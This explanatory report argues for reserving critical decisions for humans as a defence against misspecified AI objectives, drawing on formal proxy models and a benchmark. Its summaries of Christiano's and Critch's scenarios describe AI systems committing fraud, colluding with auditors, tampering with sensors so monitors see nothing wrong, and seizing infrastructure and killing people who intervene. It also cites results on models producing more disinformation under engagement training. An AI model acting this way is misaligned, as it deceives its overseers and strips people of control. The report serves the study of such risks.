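# Limiting the delegation of critical decisions to AI as a defence against misspecified objectives

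## The failure that delegation limits are meant to prevent

A delegation limit is a rule or technical restriction that keeps an AI system from making a given kind of decision alone. For example, a law may allow only a human officer to order a strike, or payment software may hold large transfers until a person approves them. Decisions kept for people in this way are called reserved decisions. One argument for these limits is that developers train AI systems toward quantities they can measure, which are seldom exactly what anybody wants. A system that pursues the wrong quantity does little damage while it only gives advice that people check, but it can do a great deal of damage once it controls investment, weapons or law enforcement. The proposal is to accept that the system's goal will stay imperfect and to keep some decisions in these areas in human hands.

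### Proxies, objectives and delegation

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Each is related to what it stands for but misses part of it.

Policing shows how a proxy goes wrong. Under Compstat, a management system that many police departments use, commanders answer for their crime figures. A department can lower its figure for rape by preventing rapes or by reclassifying reports as "unfounded", which means that the crime did not occur. In a study of this kind of management, Laurel Eckhouse used these reclassifications to detect manipulation, since police can reclassify rapes in this way but not other violent crimes. Eckhouse's model also predicts that, even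 without cheating, officers who want to serve the public can end up concentrating on work that is not in the public interest because it improves their figures.

Objective misspecification means that the goal developers give an AI system, or the reward they use to train it, leaves out or distorts part of what people want. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it similarly, as a mismatch between the objective and the developer's intention. Outer alignment is the degree to which the objective a system is trained on matches what its developers or society want. Even a perfect match would not guarantee good behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes misspecification from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but unintended behaviour in use. This report treats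 delegation limits mainly as a response to misspecification, though a limit on what a system may decide applies whatever the reason its goal is wrong.

Delegation is giving an AI system the power to settle a decision, even if a person nominally signs it. A manager who signs whatever the software recommends has delegated the decision. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says this can lead to "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop overseeing them. In "active" loss of control, the systems themselves work to undermine human control. Researchers have focused mostly on this unintended, active kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, so a search for AI systems that seize power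 could miss the problem.

### Christiano's story

In April 2021 Paul Christiano, who had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, an informal piece of fiction about a world that delegates nearly everything to systems with slightly wrong goals. The people in it have several chances to keep a decision for themselves, and Christiano explains each time why they delegate it.

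The scenario begins with an economic boom. Machine learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and help to design new factories. Other systems invest money, relying on complicated forecasts and on audits that are also produced by machines. Defence contractors use machine learning to design drones, and the US Department of Defense relies on it to decide what to buy and how to deploy it. People can still understand all this, so keeping decisions in human hands would be easier now than at any later point. A government could require officers to command the drones, or people to choose the weapons. It does not, because everyone expects battles between automated forces to move too fast for a human commander, and because American officials fear that falling even a few years behind China would make the country irrelevant. Investors keep delegating because they are afraid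 of missing out.

People then stop understanding the decisions they have delegated. Engineers can no longer tell why one robot design is better than another, or how much quality a factory has given up to save money. Arguments for an investment rest on strange claims about where the economy will be in six months. People could refuse to approve what they cannot evaluate, but they judge by results instead, and the results are good: companies pay their shareholders, the products sell, and American cities stay safe in elaborate war games. This shift also changes how developers train the systems, because the measured outcome becomes the proxy for what people want. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) said that the less people understand a domain, the more reason they have to carry out what an AI system proposes, measure what happens and reward the system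 accordingly.

The first failures are small frauds. An automated financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports a great quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city so long as the messages coming out of it can still be made to look fine. People could respond to any of these by taking investment, auditing or city defence back into human hands, but nobody does, because the frauds are easy to fix. Developers add a large penalty for fraud that comes to light later, train on the corrected accounts, and check the city by satellite as well as by radio. They set auditors to audit the auditors, and if someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred other cameras can see it. The systems learn that a good number today counts for little if something looks suspicious next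 year. These repairs change what the machines are rewarded for but leave them making the same decisions.

The automated world grows along with the systems that monitor it. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Human chief executives control little except how to delegate, and they can talk as if they understood their companies only because their ML assistants supply the talking points. Many people are frightened. They could still shut everything down, or leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. This is the last point at which Christiano describes a complete halt as within their power. They don't stop because no country can do so alone without giving up its military standing, and their own ML systems forecast this loss well. People are also getting beautiful new homes and excellent products, and it isn't clear what the harm is.

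Regulation follows the same pattern. Drones become capable of theft, kidnapping and extortion that nobody can trace to a legal person, so cities need automated defences, and governments adopt rules that make attacks traceable again. The rules depend on surveillance and bookkeeping systems that machines build and maintain. States then sign treaties that are equally hard to understand. Legislators could reserve enforcement for human officials or refuse to sign treaties they cannot read. But the rules plainly work, since nobody is dying, and governments strongly prefer protections that don't reduce competitiveness, which they can measure. Governments would be unlikely to accept a human official in the loop, because that would slow things down.

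By now the remaining human checks are of little use. An inspector who wants to know whether a factory makes widgets or weapons has to rely on another ML system. Some automated auditors report that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would understand. People who take the factory apart find huge volumes of components they can't identify.

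The failure is a catastrophe that leaves no trace in any report. One that showed up on camera would also have shown up in the forecasts, and the AI systems would have avoided it. Instead, the systems insert security holes into sensors, disrupt communications and destroy equipment too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres, replace the training data with images of optimal news forever, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene. The proxy objective is perfectly satisfied even though the people are dead or have no power left.

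In Christiano's story, which he did not offer as a forecast, the alignment problem is somewhat harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He doubted that a real society would be so unified, and thought a more likely scenario might be AI systems committing widespread fraud much earlier, until the mechanisms for correcting it broke down. In the story, roughly three years pass between a world that is merely odd and one beyond human comprehension. He guessed that this would take three to thirty years, and thought a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

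Christiano's own default picture is less dramatic. In an interview published in December 2021 (Filan, 2021), he compared humanity to a very rich person who has a lot of money on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but somehow nothing ever happens and nobody can be held accountable. In the same interview, he estimated that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds.

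### Two related stories

The first part of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a failure similar to that of the rich person without influence. It argues that machine learning widens an existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase people's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources. People patch the proxies for a while, as they do in the 2021 story. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people automate that as well. There is no attack on the sensors and no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Humans may well survive, but their values are only one influence among many, and other forces steer the world.

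A week before Christiano's 2021 story, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains a scenario called the Production Web. Companies buy software that automates management, replacing middle managers first and eventually some chief executives. Companies that don't automate begin to fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and they move to digital currencies because human banks are slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Regulators have no case to bring, because American antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who are getting cheap goods. By the time people recognise the danger, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies gradually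 use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

The objective here is cruder than in Christiano's stories, something like maximum production, with no attempt to satisfy human judges. Critch was more interested in the process than in the objective. He retold the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and governments that demand detailed reports, and the outcome was the same each time. In the last version, some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either loosen their own rules or fall behind. This suggests that if only one firm or country limits delegation by reserving a decision for humans, it may only change who carries out the next step.

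### Power given and power seized

Popular accounts of AI catastrophe tend to describe one system that becomes vastly more capable over days or months, in a world much like today's, and overpowers everyone. The table compares that scenario with the three slow ones.

| Scenario | Pressure to keep deploying | How far small fixes work | How the systems get power |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Strong, with few visible disasters to weigh against it | For a long time | People hand over more and more of it, and no takeover is needed |
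| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Strong enough to outlast many public warnings | For a while, with a lot of effort | People hand it over, and the machines later seize the sensors |
| Production Web | Very strong | For a while, but companies make less effort | Companies hand it over, and the automated economy then defends itself |
| One system, sudden gain | Hardly matters after release | There is no time to apply any | The system seizes it from a weak starting position |

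In the slow scenarios, people deliberately give AI systems their power over years. Even the violence at the end of Christiano's 2021 story comes from machines that already run the factories, the drones and the data centres. Having that control already makes a takeover much easier. Systems that control the infrastructure can use it to take over, without the extraordinary skill at persuasion or hacking that a system starting with nothing would need to defeat the rest of the world.

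Anyone who describes a slow failure has to explain why so many companies and governments keep deploying these systems as the warnings accumulate. The more separate decisions they must all get wrong, the less plausible the story is. States did not use nuclear weapons in war after 1945, even where doing so might have given them a temporary advantage, but people kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change arrived in the 1960s. Which precedent fits better depends largely on how long the damage lags behind the profit. In Christiano's story the profits are immediate and the real damage comes years later, after a string of frauds that people knew how to fix, so fossil fuels look like the better comparison.

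Small repairs to AI systems are most dangerous when they work only for a time. Each success makes people more confident, and they hand over more decisions until the systems are too capable for the repairs to work. If repairs never worked, early accidents would give governments a strong reason to stop, whereas repairs that worked indefinitely would let people make the systems safe by fixing problems as they appeared.

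The harm a misspecified objective can do depends on how far it departs from what people want and on what the system gets to decide. Better rewards, audits and sensors are attempts to improve outer alignment by bringing the objective closer to what people want. A delegation limit leaves the objective as it is and keeps chosen economic, military and governmental decisions with people. A system whose score would rise if it corrupted every camera in the country would then not also control the cameras, the drones and the police. The two approaches can be used together, and either can still work when the other is missing or fails.

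The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: a system must be capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and be deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. Work on the objective affects propensity, while delegation limits affect opportunity. Christiano said in his 2023 talk that AI systems will eventually be in a position to disempower humanity "unless we deliberately change the way we deploy AI". Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could eventually take over, but people delay reaching that point until they are confident that the systems would not try. On that view, a limit is mainly a way to delay, and delaying gets harder if Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is right that refusing to defer to AI becomes less and less competitive as systems improve.

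The limits would have to come early. Christiano told Filan that delegated work is hard to take back, partly because nothing else does it as efficiently. People also may not know whether things are going well, and by the time they find out, the AI systems may have taken control of the means people could have used to replace them. He expected that, without great care, AI systems would be running most of the militaries that mattered.

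Delegation limits help little against a single system that suddenly becomes far more capable. Such a system does not need anyone to give it control of a factory or an army. It can get around a rule about who may command drones by breaking into their software or persuading their operators. Reserving decisions for humans might somewhat weaken its starting position. The human decisions that matter in that scenario are whether to build the system and whether to release it, which people make before they delegate anything to it.

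## How reserving decisions bounds the damage from a wrong objective

Delegation limits would matter much less if developers could write down everything people want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that they can't, for the same reasons that lawyers can't write a contract for every contingency. Nobody foresees every circumstance, foreseeing more of them takes time and money, and some of what matters is hard to observe or to express in a form that a learning system can use. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to large language models, for which a complete objective would have to correctly score every possible response to every possible input.

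Economists study who should have the right to decide what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation. A delegation limit gives that right to a person for certain kinds of decisions. How much harm this prevents depends on what an AI system does to the things its objective leaves out.

### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Utility, a single score for how good the state is, rises with every attribute. A cost function also rises with every attribute, and because resources are limited, only states whose cost stays within a set limit are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value.

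People in this model can change the world only through an AI system, and the objective they give it can depend on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. This objective is called the proxy, and the attributes it leaves out are called the unmentioned attributes. The system moves the world continuously from one possible state to another and eventually maximizes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the system works.

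Their Theorem 1 is that if the system settles in some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. Suppose an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor. The system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so the system could not have been in its final state. The argument doesn't assume malice or malfunction, because taking resources from attributes the proxy doesn't count never lowers the proxy.

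Economists know a milder version of this from the workplace. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on teachers. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can therefore work better than a bonus tied to test scores.

Theorem 1 describes where optimisation ends. Developers usually stop training long before that, but unmentioned attributes often start to suffer early. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small language models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users, who picked the better of two messages. The reward did not include truthfulness. After one kind of training, Qwen3-8B beat its untrained version in about 57.5% of contests for engagement, and the share of its posts containing disinformation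 rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper tracked five kinds of harmful content in each model, and harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases. In the exception, disinformation in the other model's social media posts (Llama-3.1-8B) fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. An unmentioned attribute can therefore improve for a while, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), so utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers choose A + B as the proxy. In the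 paper's simulation, utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

Real rankings can behave similarly. In an experiment with news content, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that rewarding engagement made ideologically extreme items more visible. Users with more extreme views engaged more actively, which pushed the items they liked up the ranking. More moderate users then saw those items and interacted with them too.

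In this example, every floor is zero, A and B start at 3, and C and D start at 5. Utility is initially 16, and the platform uses 68 of its 100 units of resources. These starting values, the results that follow and the interpretation of reserved decisions as fixed attributes are this report's, not the paper's.

Assume the system uses spare resources before it takes any from C and D. It raises A and B to 5, and utility reaches 20, the highest value possible. Up to this point the proxy and the true utility rise together, so anyone watching would be pleased with the results. The system keeps going because A + B can still grow if C and D shrink. When A and B reach 7, C and D are down to 1 and utility is back at 16. The system finishes with A and B at about 7.07, C and D at zero, and utility at 14.1. Over this last stretch, the proxy rises by only 1%, from 14 to 14.14, while utility falls by almost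 2.

Now suppose that human editors keep the decisions that determine diversity and well-being, and hold both at 5. The system can use only the spare resources, so it raises A and B to 5 and has to stop there, with utility at 20.

| Decisions people reserve | A | B | C | D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| None | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Those that set C | 6.12 | 6.12 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
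| Those that set C and D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

This is an instance of Proposition 2 in the paper. If the proxy is people's true utility function with the unmentioned attributes treated as constants, and those attributes do stay constant, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. The proxy still omits those attributes, but the system can no longer reduce them to raise it. A partial limit helps less. If the editors control only diversity, the system reduces well-being as far as it can, and utility ends at 17.2.

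The perfect score of 20 was partly luck, because C and D started at their ideal values. If they had started at 1 and the editors had held them there, the system could have raised A and B only to 7 and utility only to 16. Holding an attribute constant protects it from the system but also prevents the system from improving it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this method guarantees that proxy gains are real, but not how large they will be.

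### When the proxy weighs things wrongly

Proposition 2 assumes that the proxy correctly balances the attributes it includes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong balance can do serious harm even if the proxy leaves nothing out. For example, suppose an AI agent runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective puts too much weight on the number of meals, the agent may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The paper proves that, in general, the outcome can be as bad as the worst state in which raising any attribute means lowering another.

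On the content platform, the worst such state devotes everything to a single attribute and has a utility of 10. A proxy that counts all four attributes but gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others leads to a utility of about 10.3. A proxy that leaves out diversity and well-being altogether does better, with a utility of 14.1.

Reserved decisions still help here. With C and D held at 5, the same badly weighted proxy leads to a utility of about 17.1. Even if a system ran both A and B down to zero, C and D would still contribute 10 points. People can count on those 10 points without knowing anything about the system's objective, whereas Proposition 2 requires them to get the mentioned attributes exactly right.

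Tests before release provide no such guarantee. Cross and colleagues model a case in which researchers deploy an agent only if its values almost always agree closely with human values. Unless the test demands perfect agreement, some set of values passes it and still leads a sufficiently powerful agent to the worst possible state. The proof takes human values and adds a spike in value at that state, so narrow that the test hardly ever samples it. Cross and colleagues note that this proves only that such values exist, and that training may be unlikely to produce anything so unnatural.

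In a simple example, an agent controls two railway switches and ranks three of the four settings as people do, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. If a mechanical lock made that setting impossible, the agent would pick the best of the other three. The lock works without anyone correcting the agent's values, but its designer has to know which setting causes the crash. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so finding all the dangerous ones gets much harder.

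### How far utility can fall

Utility on the content platform can't fall below zero, because none of the attributes can. Theorem 2 concerns worlds where utility can fall much further. It depends on a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. This means roughly that if the system pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either infeasible or worse than that level. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum. When it doesn't hold, some incomplete proxies don't have this effect. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the condition holds, since the more there is of something, the less another unit adds to utility relative to the resources it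 uses.

Neth accepts the mathematics but doubts that it explains why proxies fail. One objection concerns the floors. In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally, neither can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only happiness. The cost is 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty, and it can be at most 20. Fully optimising the proxy leaves happiness at 4.25 and beauty at zero. Utility therefore drops from 6 to 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2. Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us", because the system would otherwise keep reducing beauty.

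If the floor for beauty were −100 instead, the system would push beauty all the way down to it, and happiness would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, leaving utility near −96. The proxy is the same in both cases, so the floor alone accounts for the difference between a modest disappointment and a disaster. Theorem 2 proves that disaster follows if floors are low enough, but leaves open whether they are that low in practice. The starting point also matters. If all four of a platform's attributes started at 1, full optimisation would raise utility from 4 to 14.1, so delegating to a misaligned system can still be reasonable when things are already bad.

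Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. If utility can't fall below zero, for example, the set of feasible states with utility of at least zero includes states arbitrarily far away, so it is unbounded. But proxies can also fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the example of happiness and beauty, Neth maps utility into the range between 0 and 1 without changing how states are ranked. The system behaves as before and produces the same unwanted outcome, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

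Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Under Minimal Balance, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor in every state that maximises utility. By Theorem 1, full optimisation puts every unmentioned attribute at its floor, so it must then miss the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and any possible state in which it is at its floor is worse than today. Full optimisation must then leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and compares it to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it up.

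The content platform satisfies Minimal Balance, because diversity and well-being are both at 5 in the best state. It does not satisfy Actual Balance, because with well-being at zero the other three attributes could still raise utility to 17.3, above the initial 16. Full optimisation still makes the platform worse because it removes diversity as well, so Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. It would be enough for utility to be below its starting value when *all* the unmentioned attributes are at their floors, and the platform meets this weaker condition.

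Neth doesn't discuss delegation limits, but the remark about the lower bound also suggests that a limit can work by raising that bound. For example, a hospital might let an AI system set staffing levels but require a manager to approve anything below a certain number of nurses. The system still makes most of the decisions, while people keep control of the ones that could lead to the worst outcomes.

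Fairly low floors can be enough to prevent a net loss of utility. If the editors of the content platform only keep diversity and well-being from falling below 1, full optimisation ends at a utility of 16, where it started. With floors at 3, it ends at 18.8. Unlike fixing the attributes, setting floors leaves room for useful trade-offs and improvement. The weakness of floors is that the system will still drive each unmentioned attribute down to its new minimum, because Theorem 1 also applies to the raised floors.

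### Reviewing the system instead

People could also let the system decide everything and check on it from time to time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the system off.

This fails completely against the worst possible system. Proposition 3 covers a system that destroys huge amounts of an unmentioned attribute for tiny gains in the proxy. On the content platform, it might wipe out diversity for a fraction of a cent in revenue. Such a system can do net harm in any period, however short, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once and gain nothing from it.

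Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is efficient. It reduces an attribute outside the proxy only when it needs the resources to raise the proxy, and by no more than it needs. They also assume that people build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute. Theorem 3 shows that, under these assumptions, raising the proxy also raises utility as long as the world stays close enough to its state when people chose the proxy.

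The designers of the content platform happened to choose a good proxy for the starting state, in which revenue and engagement quality are the scarcest attributes and so have the highest sensitivities. Once both pass 5, diversity and well-being become scarcer and the proxy is out of date. A reviewer who checked the platform then would change the objective or stop the system.

Proposition 4 gives a rule for how often to review the system. The distance the system covers between two reviews is at most its speed multiplied by the interval. If that distance stays within the area where the proxy is reliable, each round makes things better. A system that works ten times faster therefore needs reviews ten times as often.

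Suppose the recommendation system changes the platform slowly, moving it 0.1 per day through the space of the four attributes. Utility peaks at 20 after 28 days, falls back to its starting level of 16 after about 93 days and reaches its minimum of 14.1 after 107. A review every 90 days would catch the system just before it did net harm. A system ten times as fast would peak on the third day and fall below 16 on the tenth. By the first quarterly review, the platform would have been at its worst for more than eleven weeks. This is one reason a review schedule that suits human managers may be useless for software that replaces them.

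The assumption of efficiency is doubtful. In El and Zou's experiments, one method of training Qwen to write sales pitches raised the share of pitches that misrepresented the product from 0.9% to 1.4%, while the model's success rate against the untrained version rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. The changes are small, and so is the model, but the result is closer to the wasteful system of Proposition 3 than to an efficient one.

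Reviews also come too late for irreversible decisions. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), people often cannot meaningfully limit the worst-case loss if the system has to make such a decision early, even if they can tell it the true objective later. A person therefore has to make these decisions or approve them before the system acts.

Choosing the interval is hard as well. The content platform's stopping point of 5 is easy to find because the formulas are known. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for real general-purpose systems nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, and concludes that developers need to limit the optimisation itself. For a schedule of reviews, this means choosing an interval with a large margin of safety without knowing how large the margin needs to be.

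Neth raises a more basic problem. To update the proxy correctly, people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters in the current state, but they use proxies precisely because they can't. A more modest approach is to monitor whether things are getting worse overall and stop the system if they are. This requires less knowledge, but people may still not have enough, because the harm may appear only after a delay, as in Christiano's story, or may have another cause.

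In theory, the best results come from combining reviews with fixed attributes. At each review, people find the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, let the system trade one against the other, and hold everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Proposition 5 that this eventually leads to the best possible state. If fixed attributes stand for reserved decisions, the list of reserved decisions would have to change after every review. A company might manage that within one department, but a legislature could hardly rewrite its laws so often. Neth's objection about measurement also applies here.

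### What a reserved decision controls

In the model, people can hold an attribute constant by choosing to. In reality, they can reserve a decision, but it may be only loosely connected to the attribute. For example, no one at a social media company can directly set the community's well-being. Editors might keep control of the front-page topics while the AI system decides what each user sees next, and well-being depends on both. A reserved decision protects an attribute only to the extent that the decision controls it, and delegated decisions can still affect areas that people have reserved.

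Reserving the right decisions also requires knowing what the proxy leaves out. The editors in the example chose correctly because they knew that the proxy omitted diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

One way to limit the damage from a wrong objective is to prohibit any change that people have not explicitly allowed. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies this rule to a simulated robot that has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and others require the robot to open a door or move boxes that may contain something fragile. The robot divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it has no information about, and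 it treats the last group as forbidden until the user gives permission. It asks only about features that a good plan might change, so it doesn't ask about boxes that aren't in the way.

Under this rule, users don't have to foresee every danger. Zhang and colleagues think users often lack the time, patience or foresight to do so. However, the robot may find no permitted way to do its job, or only a very slow one. The method also requires the robot to know in advance how each of its actions will change each feature. That is realistic for a simulated building with three doors, but nobody has such a model of an economy or a war. The robot also won't ask about a feature that the designers never included in the model, because that feature isn't on its list of unknown ones.

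People can sometimes protect things that nobody specified. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker, each rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because anyone who has grown up among other people knows that the employer would object and that a court would probably agree. The formal model leaves out this advantage of reserved decisions because it only holds attributes fixed and doesn't include a person who can notice the vase.

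That advantage depends on what the person is judged on. Under Compstat, for example, human commanders make the decisions but are still judged on a proxy. If a company lets an editor choose the front page but ties their pay to advertising revenue, a human makes the decision, but the proxy stays the same.

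## How a limit is built and how it can be bypassed

In the formal model, people protect an attribute by holding it fixed. A real organisation has to write rules about what an AI system may do alone, what a person sees and when that person can step in. Suppose a hospital buys its supplies through an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using software tools. The agent's objective is to keep the shelves full at the lowest price, which doesn't account for whether the gloves tear easily. The hospital could limit the agent in six ways, listed from strictest to loosest.

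| Form of limit | What the person receives | What the person can change | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system may not take part | Nothing from the system | Everything | Nobody buys anything |
| It advises and a person decides | A recommendation or a list of options | Everything, including picking something that isn't on the list | Nobody buys anything |
| It proposes and a person approves | A finished order | Often only whether the order goes ahead | The order waits |
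| It acts unless vetoed | A notice and a deadline | Whether the order goes ahead, until the deadline | The order goes ahead |
| It acts within caps on size, rate or duration | An alert when it reaches a cap | The caps | The agent keeps buying up to the caps |
| It acts and a person audits it | A record of past orders | Future rules, and any order that is still reversible | Every order stands |

The last column matters most when people are busy or absent. If the manager is off sick, the wards may run out of gloves when the hospital requires approval, or get the wrong gloves when the manager only has a veto.

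Excluding a system is easiest before anyone builds it. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that a software team first write down why simpler software would not do the job. Under their scheme, a team should not use an agent if its actions would be irreversible or high-stakes, or if nobody could verify the results. They also list actions that an approved agent may never take. For example, an agent that prepares patients for discharge from hospital may draft the patient's instructions, but it may not send them or sign the discharge order. Its draft still influences what the clinician signs.

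A veto is useful only if the person understands what the system is doing and has time to stop it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, note that some systems are too fast for a person to veto, such as the electronics that control fuel injection in a car. Caps on what a system may do work at any speed. An aircraft's autopilot may operate only within set ranges of altitude, speed and weather, and an infusion pump only within set doses and flow rates. But someone has to know the safe range beforehand, and people still watch both machines continuously. A cap can also limit time, as when the discharge agent has to stop if information is still missing from a patient's chart after two hours.

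An audit catches a mistake only if the auditor can recognise it, and leads to a repair only if the harm can be undone. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but a hospital cannot take back an injection. Manheim and Homewood think audits can still make managers more careful and keep a failure from happening twice, but are not enough to prevent loss of control.

The table orders the arrangements by how much freedom the system has, not by how safe they are. A low spending cap may protect a hospital better than a manager who approves 300 orders a day without reading them.

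### The delegation envelope

In practice, an organisation will want different limits for different actions. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal way to combine them. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking anyone. An action is in the envelope if it passes four tests:

- **Meaning:** it is what the person asked for.
- **Evidence:** the agent relied on permitted and current information.
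- **Method:** the agent followed the permitted procedure.
- **Authority:** the agent has the right to take this action.

The agent acts on its own inside the envelope and asks before acting at the boundary. If a decision falls outside the envelope, the agent either passes it to somebody with the authority to make it or does nothing.

Often nobody can be sure that an action passes all four tests, so Armesto and Kolb also define a version based on probability. If R(a) is the severity of an action a, the agent may take the action only when

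Pr(a passes all four tests) ≥ α(R(a)).

The threshold α never falls as severity rises, so a more serious action requires at least as much confidence.

Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at 90% for returnable orders under $500 and at 99% for other orders up to $5,000. The agent may not spend more than $5,000 or use a new supplier. A ward manager writes that gloves are running low. The agent takes this to mean the usual type, checks today's stock and prices, and compares quotes from approved suppliers. It is 99% confident about each of the four tests. If the tests are independent, it is about 96% confident that the order passes all of them (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96), which is enough to buy $400 worth of returnable gloves.

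The agent then finds a bulk offer for $4,000. The gloves cost less per box, but the hospital can't return them. The agent is still 96% confident, which is now too low, so it asks the manager. To place this order without asking, it would need to be about 99.75% confident about each test. It then finds a better price in a $9,000 contract with a new supplier. The contract fails the test of authority however confident the agent is about everything else, so the agent refers it to the purchasing director.

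The $5,000 limit is easy to enforce because the payment software can check it without relying on the agent. The probability is more of a problem because, if the agent estimates it, an overconfident agent will act more often than it should. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that people or systems could game such estimates or calibrate them badly. They suggest measuring how often an agent acts without authority and how often it asks unnecessarily, because an agent that refers every decision to a person is safe but useless. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

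Like any delegation limit, the envelope leaves a wrong objective in place. If the hospital's purchasing policy is based only on price, a cheap glove that tears will pass all four tests.

### How often models act when they should ask

Many instructions are less precise than a spending limit, so the agent has to judge whether it has permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this judgement in ten models with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

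The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios, with each pair meant to differ in only one respect. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. In one version the agent would move an image to the trash, where the user could recover it for 30 days, and in the other it would delete the image permanently. Twelve pairs vary whether an action is reversible. The other pairs vary whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, or whether other people will see the result.

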